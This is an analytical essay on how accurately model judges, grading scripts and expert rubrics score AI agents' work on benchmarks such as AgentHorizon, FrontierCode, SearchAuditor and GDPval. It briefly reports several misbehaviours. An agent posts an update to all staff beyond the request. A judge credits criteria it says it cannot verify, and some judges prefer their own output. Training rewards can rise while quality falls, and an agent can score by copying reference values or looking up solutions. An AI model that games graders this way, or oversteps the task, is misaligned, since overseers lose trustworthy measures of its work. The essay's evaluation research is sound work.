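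Judges with nearly equal balanced accuracy can give very different success rates. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools had a balanced accuracy of 77.7%, almost the same as Qwen without tools. Gemini passed 66% of the successes and 10% of the failures, while Qwen passed 94% of the successes and 39% of the failures. For an agent that truly completes 30% of its tasks, the measured success rate would be 27% with Gemini as the judge and 55% with Qwen.

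That calculation assumes that real agents fail in the same way as the swapped recordings. Real agents often crash, repeat themselves or give up instead, and these failures are easier to spot than a pentagon in a finished logo. AgentHorizon is therefore a good test of whether a judge checks the details of a request, but its error rates are probably too high for ordinary runs.

Judges identified side effects less reliably than any other type of failure. In one recording, someone completed the requested project update but also posted it to a channel for all staff. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the recording, while GPT-5.5 did not.

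The labels needed a lot of checking even here, where skilled people had recorded the work themselves. Reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 matched recordings because they could not tell whether the person had done the task properly. Excluding them makes the remaining successes more trustworthy but also removes the borderline cases on which people would disagree. Lù and colleagues did not measure agreement between independent annotators.

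### Why the figures range from near-perfect to poor

Shi and colleagues report the best figures of any of these studies. Three annotators scored 960 runs from CUA-Universe without seeing the judge's scores. Of the 480 runs that the judge had accepted, 475 were full successes, a precision of 99.0%, and kappa was 0.94. The error rates from the different studies are hard to reconcile at first sight:

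| Grader | Runs with human labels | Unsatisfactory runs passed | Satisfactory runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUA-Universe's judge | 960 | 1% | 5% |
| OSWorld-Verified's scripts | 361 | 0% | 14% |
| *SCALECUA* scripts, everyday applications | 100 | 50% | 16% |
| GPT-5.5 on AgentHorizon's hard examples | 528 | 10% | 28% |
| Universal Verifier, first-stage labels | 106 | 5% | 62% |

Some of the variation comes from how studies treat partial success. Shi and colleagues count a partly finished task as a failure, and their judge uses a threshold that matches this rule. Among the 480 runs it rejected, annotators found 25 full successes, 406 partial successes and 49 failures. If partial successes counted as satisfactory, the judge's precision would rise to 100%, but it would have rejected 431 satisfactory runs. With the same verdicts, agreement on the 960 runs would fall from 97% to 55%, and kappa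 from 0.94 to 0.10. The high agreement therefore depends on the judge and the annotators using the same strict standard.

A grader's measured accuracy depends as much on the choice of examples. MiniWeb's scripts were right on 98.9% of cases when the failures were empty or cut-off demonstrations, but on 88.9% of real attempts. An attempt in which nothing happened is easier to reject than the near-misses on which OSWorld 2.0's developers test their judge prompts. Lù and colleagues chose AgentHorizon's hard examples because three other models had often misjudged them. GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy was 80.9% on those examples and 92.6% on the easier ones.

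Results for the same grader design also vary with who labels the data and which agents they label. WebVoyager's judge agreed with people 85.3% of the time in its developers' own test and 78.7% in the comparison with WebJudge. Rosset and colleagues measured 67% against their in-house labels and 48% against the outside annotators' final labels. The underlying model varied across these tests, but the 67% and 48% figures both used GPT-4o, so the difference between them must come from the agents' attempts and the labels.

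The length of a run probably contributes too. Cui and colleagues found that a judge that read the trajectory became much less accurate as they allowed the agent more steps, while their judge that could inspect the machine stayed about as accurate. The runs in CUA-Universe's training data average about 48 steps, while AgentHorizon's median is 121. But AgentHorizon also has subtler failures, so we can't separate the effects of length and difficulty by comparing the two.

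Finally, graders that look at different evidence measure different things. On CRM-Agent-Bench, grading only the agent's final reply overstated strict success by 10.5 to 11.0 points. When the user asked for information, checking only the final state can miss a failure in the reply. In the task about neighbourhood maps, the agent had visited the right page and collected the names, and only its reply showed that the user never received them.

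## Checking model judges and rubrics against experts

METR's maintainers found many faults that test suites don't check for, but experts would have to repeat such a review for every new model. Experts can instead write down their standards once in a rubric, which software and model judges then apply to any number of attempts.

A model judge with a rubric can fail because the rubric doesn't match what the expert would decide on seeing the work, or because the judge misapplies the rubric. Most published comparisons give people and the judge the same rubric, so they detect only misapplication.

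### How FrontierCode grades a patch

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. FrontierCode has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives the project's guidelines and a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro.

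Hidden tests check whether the patch solves the problem, and the project's build and style commands must run without errors. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, and they must fail, because a test that passes on broken code has not detected the fault. This check is weaker when the task is to add something new, because a test that calls a new function will fail on the old code however little it verifies.

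A scope check limits which files and how many lines the agent may change. It can also use a model to check that an edit stays within a particular function. Another model judges the patch on qualities such as readability and design.

Good solutions to open-ended tasks may use different function names or error messages from the reference solution. Cognition's mutagent tool therefore uses a language model to adapt the reference tests, or the application code, to the agent's choices. This could have helped the pylint solutions that named a helper function differently. But a model that rewrites a test to fit a solution might also remove a real requirement.

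The maintainer marks a criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a merge. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. If it meets them all, it passes, and its score depends on the weights of all the criteria it meets. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model at the launch in June 2026, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Its pass rates must have been at least that high, since a passing patch can lose points on criteria that aren't blockers.

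Before a task enters the benchmark, its author checks for false passes by trying a deliberately wrong or lazy solution, and for false fails by trying a valid solution that differs from the reference. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to test whether the scores separate them. However, an author who overlooked an alternative when writing the criteria may overlook it again when testing them, which is one reason for Cognition's further rounds of review.

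### Two patches that behave alike

One FrontierCode task shows how far a maintainer's standard can go beyond working code. In jsonschema, a C++ project, the agent has to create a `LOG_WARNING()` function and use it for all warnings. The function adds the prefix "warning:" and writes to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages.

Some warnings span several lines, and one blocker requires the entire message to go through a single call to the new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through that function and wrote the others directly to standard error. Its patch scores zero, even though the program prints the same message either way.

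Lu and colleagues justify the blocker by arguing that if a developer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen.

People who only run the program have no reason to prefer one patch over another. The criterion reflects what the code's maintainers want. The task description partly supports the criterion, because it asks the agent to encapsulate all warning logs, and the later lines are part of a warning. But the description also says to use the function for every instance of "warning:" followed by a message, and only the first line has that prefix. An agent that took this sentence literally would think it had finished after changing the first line.

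Rejecting the patch is therefore a false fail if the standard is working software that meets the literal request, but a correct fail if the standard is code the maintainer would merge unchanged. A score of zero still seems harsh, because a reviewer could ask for the correction in one comment, yet the patch gets the same score as one that breaks the program.

METR dealt with strict reviewers by having them judge human patches too. It would be similarly useful to grade the code that projects merged against FrontierCode's rubric, because the benchmark's reference solutions often differ from that code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports differences in 60% of the original tasks and 80% of the tasks in the new version. Some of the changes correct real faults, such as a security vulnerability that an automated audit found in the merged code and Cognition reported to the maintainers. But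 if the merged code often failed the rubric for lesser reasons, the rubric would be stricter than the maintainers are in practice.

### What the 81% reduction refers to

Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes far fewer grading errors than older benchmarks, but they describe the result in two ways. They report an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro in one place and 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks" in another. These are different claims, because they count both wrong solutions that pass and correct solutions that fail as misclassifications.

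In Datacurve's sample of SWE-Bench Pro attempts, 8.5% were false passes and 24% were false fails. An 81% cut in false passes alone would reduce them to 1.6% of attempts but leave total errors at 25.6%. The same cut in all errors would reduce the total to 6.2%.

The announcement does not include the number of trajectories analyzed or identify who decided which solutions were correct. If the reviewers used FrontierCode's own criteria, the result would show that the grader applies those criteria consistently, not that independent maintainers would reach the same verdicts. The 81% is a company's claim about its own product, and the published account lacks the detail needed to convert it into error rates.

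### Later versions

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised benchmark began distinguishing legitimate internet use from consulting a source that contains the solution, and giving flagged runs a score of zero. Like METR's usual treatment of cheating, this rule can underrate a model that could have solved the task without the lookup.

Version 2.0 followed in October 2026, with 43% more blockers. Some of its criteria test thoroughness, meaning whether an agent meets requirements that the description omits but the agent should infer from the code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

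OpenAI's auditors counted an unstated requirement in SWE-Bench Pro as a defect only if a developer could not reasonably have inferred it. By that rule, FrontierCode's thoroughness criteria are fair if a developer could reasonably infer them from the task descriptions. Independent developers could test this by solving the tasks from the descriptions alone. Cognition's researchers did so for a random subset of tasks in FrontierCode's first version.

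Scores fell between version 1.1 and version 2.0, from 54.6% to 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 44.2% to 17.7% for Kimi K3. The stricter criteria may explain the drop, but the tasks may also be harder, since the reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average. Cognition points out that the new version separates models more clearly, which could result from more accurate grading or from harder tasks.

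### Small errors on many criteria

Adding blockers also gives the grader more chances to make a mistake. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a different kind of task, in which language models diagnosed failed web searches by AI agents and proposed a repair for each. Experts had written three to five criteria for every repair, such as which source the agent should have checked. A small model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each criterion, and a repair passed only if it met them all.

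A human annotator then judged 200 of the repairs without seeing the model's verdicts:

| | Single criteria | Whole repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Number judged | 872 | 200 |
| Model's passes that the human rejected | 30 of 713 (4.2%) | 14 of 100 (14%) |
| Model's fails that the human accepted | 43 of 159 (27%) | 21 of 100 (21%) |
| Agreement | 91.6% | 82.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The share of wrong passes more than triples from criteria to whole repairs. If a share w of the passes on single criteria are wrong, and errors are independent, the share of wrong passes among repairs with k criteria is:

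1 − (1 − w)ᵏ

With w at 4.2% and an average of 4.36 criteria per repair, this gives 17%. The observed rate of 14% (95% interval 9% to 22%) is close. At the same rate per criterion, a rubric with ten criteria would have 35% wrong passes, and one with twenty would have 58%. These extrapolations would be too high if errors cluster in the same few pieces of work.

Requiring every criterion does not necessarily make a grader more lenient. The same counts give the error rates a and f, which use the human verdicts as denominators. For single criteria, the model passed 21% of those the human rejected and failed 6% of those the human accepted. For whole repairs, it passed 15% of the bad ones and failed 20% of the good ones. The model passes a bad repair only if it misses everything wrong with it, but it fails a good repair if it wrongly rejects a single criterion.

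Wrong passes nevertheless make up a larger share of the passes for repairs than for criteria, because the human accepted only 54% of the repairs but 83% of the criteria. These rates are specific to this sample, which contains exactly 100 repairs of each verdict.

For a benchmark like FrontierCode, the main problem with extra blockers is therefore likely to be false fails. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of the criteria that a patch satisfies. It would fail 13% of good patches with seven blockers and 18% with ten (43% more blockers). FrontierCode's actual false-fail rate may be lower, because many of its checks are tests and commands that do not depend on a model's judgment.

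Liang and colleagues argue that the grading errors do not affect their comparisons, because the same grader scored every method. But a shared grader can make different errors on different systems' work, as Fiedler found, and 200 human labels spread over five methods are too few to rule that out.

### When experts disagree with one another

Liang and colleagues compared their grader with one annotator, so some of the disagreements may have been the annotator's mistakes. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared a grader with several experts and the experts with one another. Experts compared two versions of a piece of work from their occupation, such as a report, spreadsheet or presentation, without knowing who produced them, and the automated grader predicted which version they would prefer. The grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed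 with each other 71% of the time.

A grader that disagrees with experts on a third of comparisons looks poor until one works out how well a perfect grader could do. Suppose that one version is always better and that each expert independently picks it with probability e. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

e² + (1 − e)² = 0.71

This gives e = 82%. A grader that always picked the better version would therefore agree with an individual expert only 82% of the time, because the expert would be wrong in the other 18% of cases. If the real grader picks the better version with probability g, then:

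ge + (1 − g)(1 − e) = 0.66

By this calculation, the grader would be right about 75% of the time and a single expert slightly more than 80%. The calculation ignores ties, but it shows that the level of agreement among experts limits what a grader's agreement with them can mean. A grader that made fewer mistakes than the experts could still exceed 71% agreement.

There may not always be one better version. One lawyer might want a short memo and another a thorough one, without either being mistaken. No grader can satisfy both, and a 66% agreement rate isn't enough to tell whose preferences the grader follows.

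A grader that matched the experts' 71% might still be a poor substitute for them. Experts' individual mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a grader that always prefers longer documents will consistently overrate any model that writes at length. GDPval's verdicts are also only comparisons, so they do not show whether the preferred version was good enough to use.

#### Matching averages

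OpenAI's newer benchmark, LifeVal, uses rubrics to score work on everyday tasks such as managing finances or finding childcare. The requesters, who have real experience of the tasks, write the rubrics themselves. Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) checked the model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, by asking 17 human trainers to grade GPT-5.5's attempts at 30 of the tasks with the same rubrics.

The humans gave an average grade of 83.6% and the judge gave 84.2%, so the judge showed little sign of overall leniency, even though it was grading a model from the same developer. Human and model grades had a correlation of 0.86 across the 30 attempts. With so few attempts, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.73 to 0.93.

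Neither figure shows how often the judge was right about a particular criterion. The averages would still match if the judge wrongly accepted one criterion for every equally weighted one it wrongly rejected. Yang and colleagues also do not report how closely the trainers agreed with one another, so there is nothing to compare the 0.86 with. Because both averages are based on the same rubrics, neither would reflect a requirement that the task's author forgot.

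### Credit for work the judge could not see

Judges can also be lenient about particular kinds of content even when their averages look sound. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Scale AI's own grading of office work. A model judge received a financial memo that was known to be correct, but the software that prepared the memo extracted the text and tables and left out the charts. The judge marked the chart criteria as met while stating that it could not verify them.

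The judge gave the correct memo only 0.5 overall, so missing evidence did not always raise scores. When the researchers added a vision model to read the charts, the memo's score rose to 0.98. With this setup, the judge also caught a real error in another memo, where a frontier model had drawn a loss as a gain, and lowered that memo's score to 0.35. The judge could not have detected the error from the text alone. Anthropic's advice to let judges answer "Unknown" addresses the same problem, as long as the scoring does not count "Unknown" as a pass.

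These are single cases, so they do not show how often work receives unearned credit. Evidence that judges favour their own work is also limited, though Epoch AI found in its November tests that models preferred their own output to better human work.

A judge can also give different scores to the same work. Shi, Sharma and colleagues gave their production judge three copies of one piece of work, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. Averaging repeated scores would reduce this variation but not remove an error that the judge makes every time.

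Leniency does more harm when the judge supplies the reward in training. Scale Labs, the company's research group, reports that a judge's scores can keep rising while the true quality of the work declines. Its researchers reduced the problem with a small change inspired by dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training.

### Mixing programs and judges

A grading program always gives the same result for the same file, but it can pass badly flawed work. Shi, Sharma and colleagues had coding models write 603 grading programs for office tasks, and every program gave full marks to the reference answer. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, which would make the document useless to a requester.

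None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 detected the error but lowered the total score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item in a weighted average. Polished but wrong work can therefore pass even when the grader detects the mistake.

The researchers recommend making a few essential facts into hard gates, so that a document with the wrong headline figure fails outright, and using a weighted average for everything else. SearchAuditor's results are a reason to use few gates, since each one adds a chance of rejecting good work. The grading of one OSWorld 2.0 task relies too heavily on a single check. The task involves reading emails and compiling a checklist across ten files, but the grader makes only one comparison with a reference file and awards either 0 or 1. A leading model got 0 and two weaker models got 1.

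In Scale AI's method, professionals first write the criteria. If a program can check a criterion accurately, as with a count or a file format, the developers write one. A model judge handles the rest, and a human expert verifies that the judge receives everything it needs. Before using a new program, the developers give it a defective document and confirm that the score falls.

They also remove criteria that reward the same thing more than once. In one task, agents had to turn messy data into a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck, and the old rubric gave credit for the same figures in all three. An agent could score well by copying the reference values without cleaning any data. The revised grader recalculates the results from the submitted work and uses the reference only as a secondary check.

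The programs agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. This figure excludes the items the judge failed, and it measures agreement with the judge rather than with experts. The researchers settled the disagreements by hand, so they would have missed any error that the program and the judge both made. They give no error rates against experts for the combined system, so it is unknown how much that system improves on a judge alone.

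Deliberately corrupting a document is an easy way to look for false passes, because the researchers know which number is wrong and don't need an expert to label the result. But this test covers only the errors they think to introduce, and a grader that rejected every document would pass it. To find false fails, they also have to submit good work that differs from the reference, as FrontierCode does.
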